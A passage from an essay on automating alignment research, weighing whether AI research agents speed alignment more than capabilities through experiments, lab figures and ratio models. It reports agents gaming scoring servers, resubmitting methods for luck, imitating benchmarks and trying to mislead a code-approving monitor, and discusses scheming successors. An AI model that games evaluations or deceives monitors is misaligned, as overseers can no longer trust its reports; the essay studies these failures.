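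*AI Safety Isn't So Unique*, an essay on research automation, argues that capabilities research also takes judgement, because researchers must choose the right score to measure even though the scores are easy to read. In any science, the final value of a discovery can take years to become clear, and developers can't wait to see whether a paper leads to a cure for Alzheimer's disease before giving a model feedback on it. Developers in every field therefore have to train automated researchers on short-term substitutes for that value, and alignment is not much worse off in this respect. People can check whether a safety paper is technically correct, or whether other researchers build on it, about as well as they can in other fields. Only the last step, judging whether the work will keep a superintelligence safe, is unusually hard.

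This reply seems right about most of the steps, but the disagreement is largely about the last one. Alzheimer's researchers can eventually run a trial and find out that a drug has failed, whereas alignment researchers may have to rely on their judgement before they can safely run an equivalent test.

| Part of alignment research | How people can check it | Replies that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a known score, such as an audit result | Look at the score, while watching for cheating | Leike's list of measures, and Carlsmith's "number go up" work |
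| Running and interpreting experiments | Run more experiments | Carlsmith's comparison with normal science |
| Choosing scores and research directions | Expert judgement, and later results | *AI Safety Isn’t So Unique*, and Leike's point that taste takes little time |
| Judging whether a more capable system is safe | Mostly argument, before any safe trial | None fully |

Carlsmith thinks that people may not need any major conceptual advances to build an alignment MVP, and that automated empirical research could then help them learn to evaluate conceptual work. For instance, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then have physicists from other fields try to reproduce them with the model's help. This would test whether an oversight method works for people who can't judge the answer themselves. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical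 arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them.

Some commenters on Carlsmith's essay doubted that this would be enough. One gave an example from biology, in which two experiments produced repeatable but very different times for the removal of a chemical messenger in the brain, about 1 and 10 milliseconds. The commenter thought that one experiment had measured something else, and that repeating them would never reveal this because someone first has to think of it. Carlsmith replied that he classifies research by how people can check it, not by the thinking it takes, and that people could test this idea once someone had proposed it. The commenter answered that people can often confirm a mistake that an AI points out, but not its claim that nothing is missing, which is the kind of claim an overall safety assessment depends on.

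Another commenter worried that an AI might learn to produce work that looks good to people instead of work that is good. On problems that people can judge, work that looks good is also good, so success there wouldn't show which one the AI had learned to produce. Planted errors would help only if they resembled the errors the AI makes on its own.

### Empirical, conceptual and direct work

If AI will automate some parts of alignment research much sooner than others, people have to decide which parts to speed up. In *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought, a research organisation, suggests treating three kinds of work separately: empirical research, conceptual research and direct alignment work.

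Empirical research means designing and running experiments once somebody has decided what to measure. For example, an agent might compare ten training methods to see which most reduces sycophancy. Automating this work takes nearly the same abilities as automating capabilities research, so companies will develop them anyway. Cotton-Barratt therefore doesn't consider speeding up this kind of automation a priority. Most of the areas on Leike's list count as empirical research once people have defined the scores.

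This applies the previous section's argument about marginal contributions to one part of alignment research. It doesn't mean that empirical alignment work is unimportant. If a large amount of cheap experimental labour is coming, people should prepare good questions and metrics for it, because otherwise the agents will improve whatever metrics happen to be available.

Conceptual research includes deciding what those numbers should be. The same person often designs a test and runs it, but Cotton-Barratt counts the design as conceptual research because it is harder to automate and AI companies may not do it by default. He thinks speeding up the automation of conceptual research is probably worthwhile, though somewhat risky because it could also help with dangerous technologies. To speed it up, people could collect good examples of conceptual reasoning for training, or build benchmarks that AI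 researchers can try to improve on.

A benchmark for conceptual reasoning would give developers something to train against. But it would have the weakness Bowkis and colleagues describe, because its answers would come from human judgement. Narrow questions might be a good place to start, because philosophers agree more about whether an objection is good than about the big questions in their field.

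Direct alignment work tries to make a particular system more aligned, while empirical research studies what makes systems aligned in general. Cotton-Barratt compares the first to engineering and the second to science. An agent doing direct work could search training data for examples that reward dishonesty, or supervise a model while it learns. In the most ambitious version, a model that already cares about being aligned would examine its own training and decide which changes to accept. This would use the model's full intelligence for alignment, but it could also go badly wrong, because people may be unable to tell whether the model cares enough at the start.

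### Improving the skills that alignment lacks

Some researchers want to make AI better at conceptual reasoning before it becomes much better at everything else. They would leave ordinary engineering, one of Leike's two groups of research tasks, to the ML field and help with the other group, the judgements specific to alignment.

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny consider a company that plans to hand over nearly all its safety research and strategy to AI, perhaps because it has no time to do anything else. They say that besides doing ML research, the AI would need to handle messy conceptual questions, foresee safety problems and make good decisions when feedback is poor or absent. It would also have to try honestly to do these things when nobody could check its work.

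Greenblatt and Stastny think the company should hand over to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the task requires, because more capable systems are more likely to scheme and are harder to oversee. AIs that match top human experts might already work more than thirty times as fast. Their first task would be to improve the alignment and judgement of their successors, so they would not have to be perfect at the start.

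How well this works depends on how much extra effort it takes to keep each new generation trustworthy, compared with the effort spent on making it more capable. If the two are equal, half of the effort goes to capabilities. If trustworthiness takes ten times as much, only an eleventh does, and the company could lose its lead to less careful rivals. Greenblatt and Stastny guess that well-chosen AIs would have a more than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks with a lead of about one month. They put a question mark after this figure, and it assumes that the handover itself goes well.

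One of their readers explained on LessWrong how better conceptual skills could make a handover safer. Suppose an AI normally becomes good enough at conceptual work only once it is also capable enough to deceive its developers. If researchers can improve the conceptual skills separately, the company can stop at a less dangerous model and has more time to test it. Companies might neglect these skills because ML research makes money sooner and is easier to turn into training exercises.

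This benefit depends on the company stopping training earlier. If it trains until a fixed date anyway, it gets a model that is just as capable in other ways and better at reasoning, possibly including reasoning about how to deceive people. Another participant in the discussion described an AI whose goals conflict with people's but which hasn't thought those goals through. Better conceptual reasoning could lead it to notice the conflict.

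Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, suggests making AI better at strategy. Systems that understood the situation well enough might conclude that they were not good enough at alignment to build their own successors safely, and could help people arrange a pause. Dai acknowledges that this works only if the systems are already aligned, and that misaligned ones would use their strategic skill to take over. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* recommends that any joint project between countries also speed up helpful AI capabilities in particular.

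The LessWrong post that opposes speeding up alignment-relevant skills, discussed in connection with the ratio model, doubts that anyone can improve these skills separately from others. Current AI is unreliable on tasks without known answers, which holds back capabilities research too. Training on logic puzzles has improved models' scores on unrelated mathematics tests, and step-by-step prompting also helped well beyond the problems researchers first tried it on. The post accepts that narrow philosophical skill may do little for capabilities research, but argues that a method for improving it would probably improve other messy reasoning too, or that companies could adapt the method to do so. Its author would reconsider if someone showed that a narrow skill could be improved without using a more general method.

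The comparison with other sciences supports this objection. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues that good research in any field needs much the same conceptual skill, so companies have a reason to develop it. If so, alignment researchers will probably get it from companies eventually, but a safety researcher who develops it sooner also helps every capabilities team. The proposal works best if conceptual skill matters much more to alignment than to capabilities and companies would otherwise neglect it.

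The post recommends working on alignment directly, for instance by making models less aware of safety tests, because it considers trust a tighter limit than skill and current models still flatter users and sometimes lie. This work could help many plans and would probably do less to speed up capabilities.

The ratio model shows how much these objections matter. Suppose conceptual reasoning takes up half the time in alignment research and a tenth of the time in capabilities research, and better AI makes that reasoning three times as fast.

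| Assumption | Speed-up of alignment (a) | Speed-up of capabilities (c) | a/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning matters mainly to alignment | 1.5 | 1.07 | 1.4 |
| It takes up half the time in both fields | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| It matters mainly to alignment, but nobody trusts the AI's alignment work | 1 | 1.07 | 0.93 |

The last case is possible because a capabilities team can use an AI it doesn't fully trust. If the AI proposes a new training method, the team can try it and look at the score. But when an AI gives an alignment team a new argument that a system is safe, the team has to work out whether the argument is correct. So researchers who want to improve an AI's conceptual skills also need a way to check the work those skills produce, at least on questions where someone knows the answer.

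## What experiments with automated alignment researchers show

In 2026 Anthropic ran two experiments in which AI agents worked on alignment problems whose solutions could be scored. The agents did better than human researchers in both, although neither comparison was on equal terms. The experiments also show that a developer would have to change little to make the same agents work on capabilities.

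### Learning from a weaker teacher

In the first experiment, Wen and colleagues gave agents the weak-to-strong problem, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one's answers. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong model 4 billion. The models' main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. The other two tasks were to judge whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems were correct.

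The agents tried to raise the "performance gap recovered" (PGR), which is 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would after learning from correct answers.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97. The agents decided for themselves what to try, sent their results to a server that returned a PGR, and shared findings and code with one another. The run cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

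This comparison favours the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The people also tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could submit as many results as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test data.

Still, the best method also worked on other data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment, reports that it achieved a PGR of 0.94 on the mathematics task and 0.47, twice the human baseline, on the programming task. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made programming results worse.

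The researchers then tried a method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. The method improved the score by half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic describes this as a trial of the agents' "most effective method", but Wen and colleagues name a different one in the full write-up, with a PGR of 0.78. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the best method would have transferred. Wen and colleagues suspect they got too little information out of Sonnet 4 because they asked it to choose between two answers without reasoning first. They also warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

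Some agents found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it could ignore the teacher. On the programming task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents also worked out correct answers from the scoring server by changing their answer to one test question at a time and checking whether the PGR rose. The researchers disqualified the results they caught but had predicted none of these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

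### Ten alignment failures

The August study by Chen and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, to work on ten different alignment failures. For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, and five others then spent up to 48 hours looking for a training method that would reduce it. The models they trained had between 2 and 7 billion parameters.

An agent had to describe its method in a short paper before each half-hour training run on a single GPU, so that it could not adjust its reasoning to fit the results. An AI monitor checked the agent's code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or a stronger model's answers.

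The score resembles PGR, but its ceiling is perfect behaviour. If a model behaves well in 40 per cent of cases and training raises this to 70 per cent, the method has closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each. This gave them a reason to improve every benchmark, because a method that closes 90 per cent of the gap on one and 10 per cent on another scores 30 per cent, not 50, and a method that leaves one benchmark unimproved scores zero.

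| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
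| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret actions to gain an unnecessary advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
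| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

The shares aren't strictly comparable, because the benchmarks and models differ. They also come from benchmarks on which the agents were trying to raise scores, so Chen and colleagues hid another benchmark for each failure from the agents. The agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks.

For each failure, the researchers picked the leading method with the best hidden score and tested it in two more ways. These methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced nearly all the failures in automated audits with a tool called Petri. The audits are the better evidence because nobody had used Petri to choose the methods. But when the agents worked with only one benchmark for a failure, their methods did not generalise, so the results depend on people supplying several good benchmarks.

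Chen and colleagues originally claimed in their study's title that automated researchers could "reliably" mitigate alignment failures. The revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure. Its abstract now says that the methods "largely" preserve general capability. The new title fits the evidence better, because new or very rare failures have no benchmark for the agents to improve on.

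The agents mostly adapted techniques from the literature. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which built on earlier work. For power seeking, 95 per cent trained the model to prefer the better of two answers. The share of the sycophancy gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent without the literature survey, and from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent without the forum where agents shared results. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, and even the two starting figures differ by six points, so these effects could partly be due to chance.

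### The human comparison

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, all of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues implemented every idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven failures, the best agent method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

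The people could not run experiments or revise their ideas. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved every benchmark and passed the check on general capability, but someone who had seen those results might have fixed the problem in an afternoon.

The agents' winning method was also the best of about 150, so some of its lead may be luck. Suppose 150 methods all truly close 50 per cent of the gap, and random variation typically moves a measured score by 5 points. The highest-scoring one will then appear to close about 63 per cent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

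The two approaches cost similar amounts. An agent cost about $4 per hour in model use, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, plus GPUs. A person at the study's rate of $150 per hour cost up to $1,200. A developer could spend this money on a day of an experienced researcher's thinking or two days of automated trial and error. Trial and error seems the better value for problems where each trial takes 30 minutes and produces a clear score.

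In 30 runs of each kind, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. This applies only to choosing a training method, because people had already chosen the failures and the benchmarks. Some guidance did help in the first experiment, where Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to explore. Those agents made much faster progress than agents without such suggestions, which soon converged on similar ideas.

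### Cheating

After the runs, Chen and colleagues used AI monitors to search the transcripts of all 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its code. Some transcripts contained more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 methods, a lucky resubmission, ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted.

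The eight attempts to mislead the monitor matter most for safety. They make up 0.5 per cent of all attempts. At that rate, a laboratory that ran a million attempts would have about 5,000 like them. The true rate could be higher, because this figure includes only what the monitors caught. Opus 4.8, the model behind the agents, also made the final decision on each suspicious transcript. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring.

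### Training a stronger successor

Chen and colleagues also tried a small version of one step in Leike's plan by having Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The early Opus 4.8 was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, scoring 158 on Epoch AI's index of general capability compared with Sonnet 5's 156. It had already received some alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic gives a model before release.

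Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. It worked on all ten failures at once and tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, scoring them with Petri audits. Its best solution closed 65 per cent of the gap to perfect behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. That solution used about 2,400 training examples, while published training procedures for open models have used hundreds of thousands or more.

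This is the study's most relevant result for the plan, because the model was close to the frontier and the teacher was the weaker of the two. But Sonnet 5 was improving the same audit score that the researchers reported, the audit covered only ten known failures, and 65 per cent was the best of many attempts. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a company might well want to do. A two-point lead in general capability is also very small compared with the gap between people and a superintelligence.

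### Redirecting the agents

To see how much these tools would also help capabilities research, suppose a developer wanted to use the August set-up to make a small model better at mathematics.

| Part of the set-up | Change needed |
|---|---|
| Literature survey | A different topic |
| Choosing and describing a method | None |
| Approving the code | None, though a developer might allow training on a stronger model's answers |
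| Training the model | None |
| Scoring | Different benchmarks |
| Leaderboard and shared forum | None |
| Hidden benchmark | A different benchmark |
| Petri audit | None if the developer wants a safety check, otherwise unnecessary |

Even the scoring would need little work to suit capabilities research. The August set-up already measures general capability with three benchmarks, for knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, and a large fall on any of them disqualifies a method. The developer could instead make the mathematics score the target and use the safety benchmarks to disqualify methods. The code for both Anthropic experiments is public, so other developers could do this too.

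The methods from the first experiment could also help capabilities research. A company that wants a more helpful chatbot has to predict which answers people will like, often from unreliable ratings. The agents worked on ways to learn more from unreliable ratings, and the trial on Sonnet 4 used a dataset about helpfulness. Their methods would add little where correct answers are plentiful, because a PGR of 1 only matches the performance that training on those answers would have produced. They could be valuable for both alignment and capabilities on tasks that people find hard to judge.

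Wen and colleagues point out that the agents document every failed idea, which published papers rarely do, and that developers could also use these records to train future automated researchers. Much of what a model learned from them, such as when to abandon an experiment, would help it with any kind of ML research.

Other evidence suggests that the agents would also do well on other measures. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, the model that Wen and colleagues used, tried to improve on published methods for 20 scientific benchmarks. It beat them by 10.4 per cent on average, although three benchmarks account for about 60 per cent of that gain. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists the weak-to-strong experiment alongside several similar projects that aimed to improve capabilities. In one, agents searched for faster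 ways to train a small language model and beat the human record.

These projects also limit how much the alignment experiments can be blamed for speeding up capabilities. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve was already using language models to propose and test better algorithms in 2025, so capabilities researchers did not need Anthropic's code to learn that this kind of search works. Only the safety benchmarks and the precautions against cheating took special effort. The benchmarks are of little use for capabilities. The precautions would help any automated research, but a capabilities team would have needed to develop something like them anyway.

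None of this measures whether automation speeds up alignment research more than capabilities research. To measure that, researchers could give the same agents one alignment task and one capabilities task, with the same budget, and compare them with people who can also run experiments. If the agents needed six hours for each result, while people needed 60 hours for the alignment result and 30 for the capabilities result, a would be 10 and c would be 5 on these tasks. Comparing the share of the gap closed would not be enough, because closing half the gap may be far easier on one benchmark than on another. The tasks would also have to be typical of their fields, which is harder to ensure in alignment.

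### What the capability check leaves open

The general capability check tests whether a method made the model much worse on three benchmarks. A method fails only if the 95 per cent confidence interval of a score (the range that probably contains the true value) is entirely below that of the untrained model. Suppose the untrained model gets 60 per cent right on a benchmark of 500 questions, which gives an interval of about 56 to 64 per cent. A trained model that gets 52 per cent right has an interval of about 48 to 56 per cent. The two intervals just overlap, so the method passes despite a fall of eight percentage points.

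The check also does not flag improvements, so a method that reduced sycophancy and made the model much better at mathematics would pass. Chen and colleagues used the check to avoid an alignment tax, and it makes sense for that purpose. To measure capabilities externalities, they would also have to report gains, and use more than three benchmarks. They note that their methods may have harmed abilities they did not measure, but the methods may also have improved some of those abilities.

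*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Shanghai AI Laboratory, illustrates the problem. It describes an automated search for better safety training. The system attacks a model with several kinds of jailbreak, collects the attacks that succeed, and tries different ways of training the model to resist them. OpenAI's older GPT-4o model guides the search by choosing and adjusting methods that people developed. If the best version of the model passes a check, the process repeats with that version.

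Zheng and colleagues applied ReSI to four models with 14 billion to several hundred billion parameters. They then tested the models against an attack that was not used in the training and that spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation. The attack's average success rate fell from 86 to 31 per cent. It succeeded more than half the time against each of the four frontier models tested for comparison, including Claude Opus 5. The result supports the claim that automated search can reduce a failure that researchers know how to measure, though the experiment was not a replication of the August study.

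ReSI's check covers how well a model follows instructions and whether it still answers harmless questions. It compares each new version with the original model, so small losses can't add up unnoticed over several rounds. But it doesn't cover knowledge and reasoning, which Zheng and colleagues measured separately.

| Model | Science reasoning, before and after | Broad knowledge, before and after |
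|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 71.2 → 66.2 | 73.4 → 70.1 |
| Qwen | 83.8 → 86.9 | 85.7 → 84.9 |
| DeepSeek | 87.4 → 88.4 | 87.2 → 86.3 |
| Safin | 72.2 → 73.7 | 77.1 → 79.4 |

Ministral passed the check even though its score fell five points on science reasoning and three on knowledge. Safin improved on both. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the changes may be noise, but the check would not have detected them even if they were large and certain.

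A developer could also redirect most of ReSI to capabilities research. The attacks are specific to safety, but a capabilities team could replace them with problems that the model gets wrong. It could then use the same small trials, larger trials and final check to search for the training that fixes most of those problems.

Even a perfect check on the trained models would not cover the research agents themselves, which can work on a mathematics benchmark as well as fix sycophancy.

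### Research questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested Opus 4.8, the model used in the August study, on research questions that had no score. They took the main question from each of two unpublished papers, gave an agent six days and $3,000 of model use per question, and asked researchers who wrote those papers to review the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them, which is close to alignment. The other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data, a more ordinary ML problem.

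The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty GPU set-ups. Both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own. But the agents tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on them too quickly. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

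The agents also made poor use of criticism. The AI reviewers they could consult found many of the flaws that the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues saw no sign of the tricks that agents used in the Anthropic experiments. They found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results, and the agents abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Subordinate agents misreported results in five cases, but the main agent caught all of them.

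Two questions are far too few to show whether open-ended alignment research is harder for agents than other open-ended research, and the agents failed at both in much the same way. The reviewers had also already answered the questions themselves and knew that an AI had written the papers. Several members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which they disclose as a possible bias. A second test on the tables question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, produced similar failures.

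Stronger models might do better, but Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's Fable 5 because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Such limits could make it harder for outsiders to use a model for capabilities research, but here they also kept Fable 5 out of a study of how well developers can control personas.

If these results hold more widely, agents can already speed up research that has a score, but they help much less with other research. The effect on a/c depends on how much of each field's work has a score. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. Suppose scored work takes up 80 per cent of the time in capabilities research and 50 per cent in alignment research, and agents make that work ten times as fast. Capabilities research would then go 3.6 times as fast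 and alignment research 1.8 times as fast, so a/c would be about 0.5. If the shares were the other way round, a/c would be about 2.

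## How laboratory investment divides between capabilities and alignment

A company that owns research agents decides how to divide their time between capabilities and alignment. This decision can affect the ratio of alignment progress to capabilities progress (a/c) as much as the agents' skills do. Critics of laboratories' investment in automated research expect capabilities to get most of the agents' time, even at companies that sincerely want to solve alignment.

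### The case that investment favours capabilities

Companies use the same research agents across many teams. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agent use throughout the company's research organisation, including by people who build infrastructure or manage projects. By mid-August, the median researcher by agent use was spending more than $600 a day on agents at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was spending more than $7,000. Better agents help all of these people, whatever their field.

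Most of the field's researchers work on capabilities, but that does not by itself lower a/c. A tool that doubles everyone's output adds far more capabilities work than alignment work, but both fields move twice as fast, so a/c stays at 1. Faster capabilities progress would still leave less time for legislation and serial research. To show that a/c falls below 1, critics need a reason to expect capabilities to get more than its existing share of the new resources.

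One reason is that a more capable model attracts more customers, and the company can spend their money on chips to train the next one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider it self-evident that this is already happening at individual AI companies. Alignment work also brings in money when customers notice the difference, as they did with RLHF, but they may not notice whether a model would deceive its developers in a rare situation.

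A more capable model is a better research agent, so capabilities researchers improve their own tools as they work. Alignment researchers can use these agents too, but progress in alignment makes agents more productive only indirectly, for example by making them trustworthy enough to work unsupervised.

In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, a response to OpenAI's 2023 announcement, thezvi pointed out that a human-level alignment researcher is also a human-level capabilities researcher. He argued that alignment draws on general skills and knowledge, so nobody can isolate it as a safe, narrow field. He worried that the project was "capabilities in disguise", intentionally or not. OpenAI now gives the same overlap as a reason for optimism, since an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. Both seem right that the skills overlap, but that doesn't determine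 which work OpenAI will assign to its automated researchers.

### Why the split can matter more than the tool

Suppose the industry does 100 units of research a year, 5 on alignment and 95 on capabilities, and automation multiplies the total by 5. If alignment's share stays at 5 per cent, it gets 25 of the 500 units, and both fields advance five times as fast. If companies raise its share to 20 per cent, alignment gets 100 units and capabilities gets 400.

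The table also shows how long dangerous systems would take to arrive if they were five years away at the original pace.

| Research multiplied by | Alignment's share | a | c | a/c | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 20% | 20 | 4.2 | 4.75 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 50% | 50 | 2.6 | 19 | 1.9 |
| 1 (no automation) | 20% | 4 | 0.84 | 4.75 | 5.9 |

If alignment's share goes from s to s′ and automation multiplies all research by m, then

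a = m · s′/s and c = m · (1 − s′)/(1 − s).

Dividing a by c cancels m, so in this model a/c depends only on the split. Companies that moved to 20 per cent would do the same amount of alignment work before dangerous systems arrived with or without automation, but without it they would have nearly six years to do the work instead of 14 months.

Supporters of automation can answer that companies could not quickly hire four times as many alignment researchers but can reassign agents in an afternoon. This is probably the best argument for automation within the model, because it makes a large change in the split practical. But if companies leave the split alone, automation only brings the date forward.

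Companies can also compensate for a tool that favours capabilities by changing the split. Suppose agents are twice as useful for capabilities research as for alignment research, so that a/c would be 0.5 at the old split. Companies could bring it back to 1 by raising alignment's share from 5 to about 9.5 per cent. That may be easier than making agents twice as good at alignment research without also making them better at capabilities research.

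A single company has less influence. Suppose five equally large companies all automate, and only one raises alignment's share to 20 per cent. The industry's average share is then 8 per cent and a/c is about 1.65. This gain also depends on the company sharing its alignment results and on its rivals using them.

The model leaves out diminishing returns. Twenty times as much research won't produce twenty times as much progress if researchers pursue the best ideas first and sometimes duplicate one another's work. If progress grows with the square root of effort, a 20 per cent share speeds up alignment about 4.5 times and capabilities about 2.1 times. The ratio a/c then falls from 4.75 to 2.2, which still favours alignment.

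Computing power may limit both capabilities and alignment research. Agents and their experiments both run on chips, so a safety team with more agents but no more GPUs for experiments may only end up with more experiments waiting. People's time may also be a limit. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code. Reviewers may become the bottleneck sooner in alignment, where scores can replace less of the human checking.

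Finally, some alignment work spills over into capabilities. If every unit of alignment research also counted as a full unit of capabilities research, c would be 5 at any split, because moving agents to alignment would no longer slow capabilities down. With a 20 per cent share, a would still be 20, so a/c would be 4. Ordinary spillover therefore doesn't make reallocation pointless. But a rare discovery with a very large effect on capabilities, as Habryka believes RLHF was, could do more damage than this uniform rate implies.

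### What the laboratories have disclosed

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI also reported that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours as a workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Eight hours of running time count the same whether the agent succeeds or fails.

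People still direct much of the work. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to grow more slowly than these figures, because the tasks that agents do worst will take up more of researchers' time.

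Anthropic published its own figures on 17 September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its R&D Automation Index uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26 per cent in August. It at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent but did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

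Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges a risk in using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The 26 per cent figure could therefore reflect rating errors as well as progress. It is also weak evidence about a/c, because it combines safety and capabilities research.

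Anthropic estimated that about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI R&D in the week of 13 to 20 July went to safety work. The company described its estimates as conservative and warned that computing power is an imperfect measure, because safety research can take a lot of people's time without needing as much computation as training a frontier model.

Anthropic also gave a figure of about 12 per cent, which journalists have interpreted in two ways. Raj, Mint and Business Today take it as safety's share of the computing power for AI-driven R&D. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) says that AI-driven R&D used 12 per cent of all R&D computing power. If the first interpretation is correct, safety's share of computing power is twice as large in AI-driven R&D as in R&D overall, which weakens the critics' case as it applies to Anthropic.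 If the second is correct, the figure doesn't show how the agents divide their work between safety and capabilities.

A safety share of 6 to 12 per cent would leave at least 88 per cent for everything else. Alignment may get less than the safety share, since safety can include other work, such as preventing misuse. Bloomberg's Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes this share as going to "safety monitoring", which sounds narrower than safety research.

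In late October, EconoTimes was still reporting figures from one week in July, and OpenAI's September post does not give safety's share. The best published evidence therefore covers one company for one week. It supports the claim that most computing power goes to capabilities, but a single week can't show whether automation has made alignment's share smaller.

### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

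Anthropic's estimates from spring 2026 suggest that AI had not yet doubled the pace of the company's research. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic as saying that doubling overall progress with AI would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed.

Redwood Research is very sceptical of that estimate. If staff really were four times as productive, ten times that gain would mean working about forty times as fast. Redwood guesses that working five times as fast would be enough to double progress, and says that another model of AI timelines implies about eight times. If progress rises as a fixed power of working speed, Redwood's guess implies that a fourfold gain would already make progress about 1.8 times as fast. So either the fourfold productivity gain overstates how much faster people work, or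 overall progress was closer to doubling than Anthropic thought.

Whether the acceleration can sustain itself depends on how much each improvement in AI contributes to the next. Cunningham and colleagues model this using algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, which helps researchers find still better algorithms.

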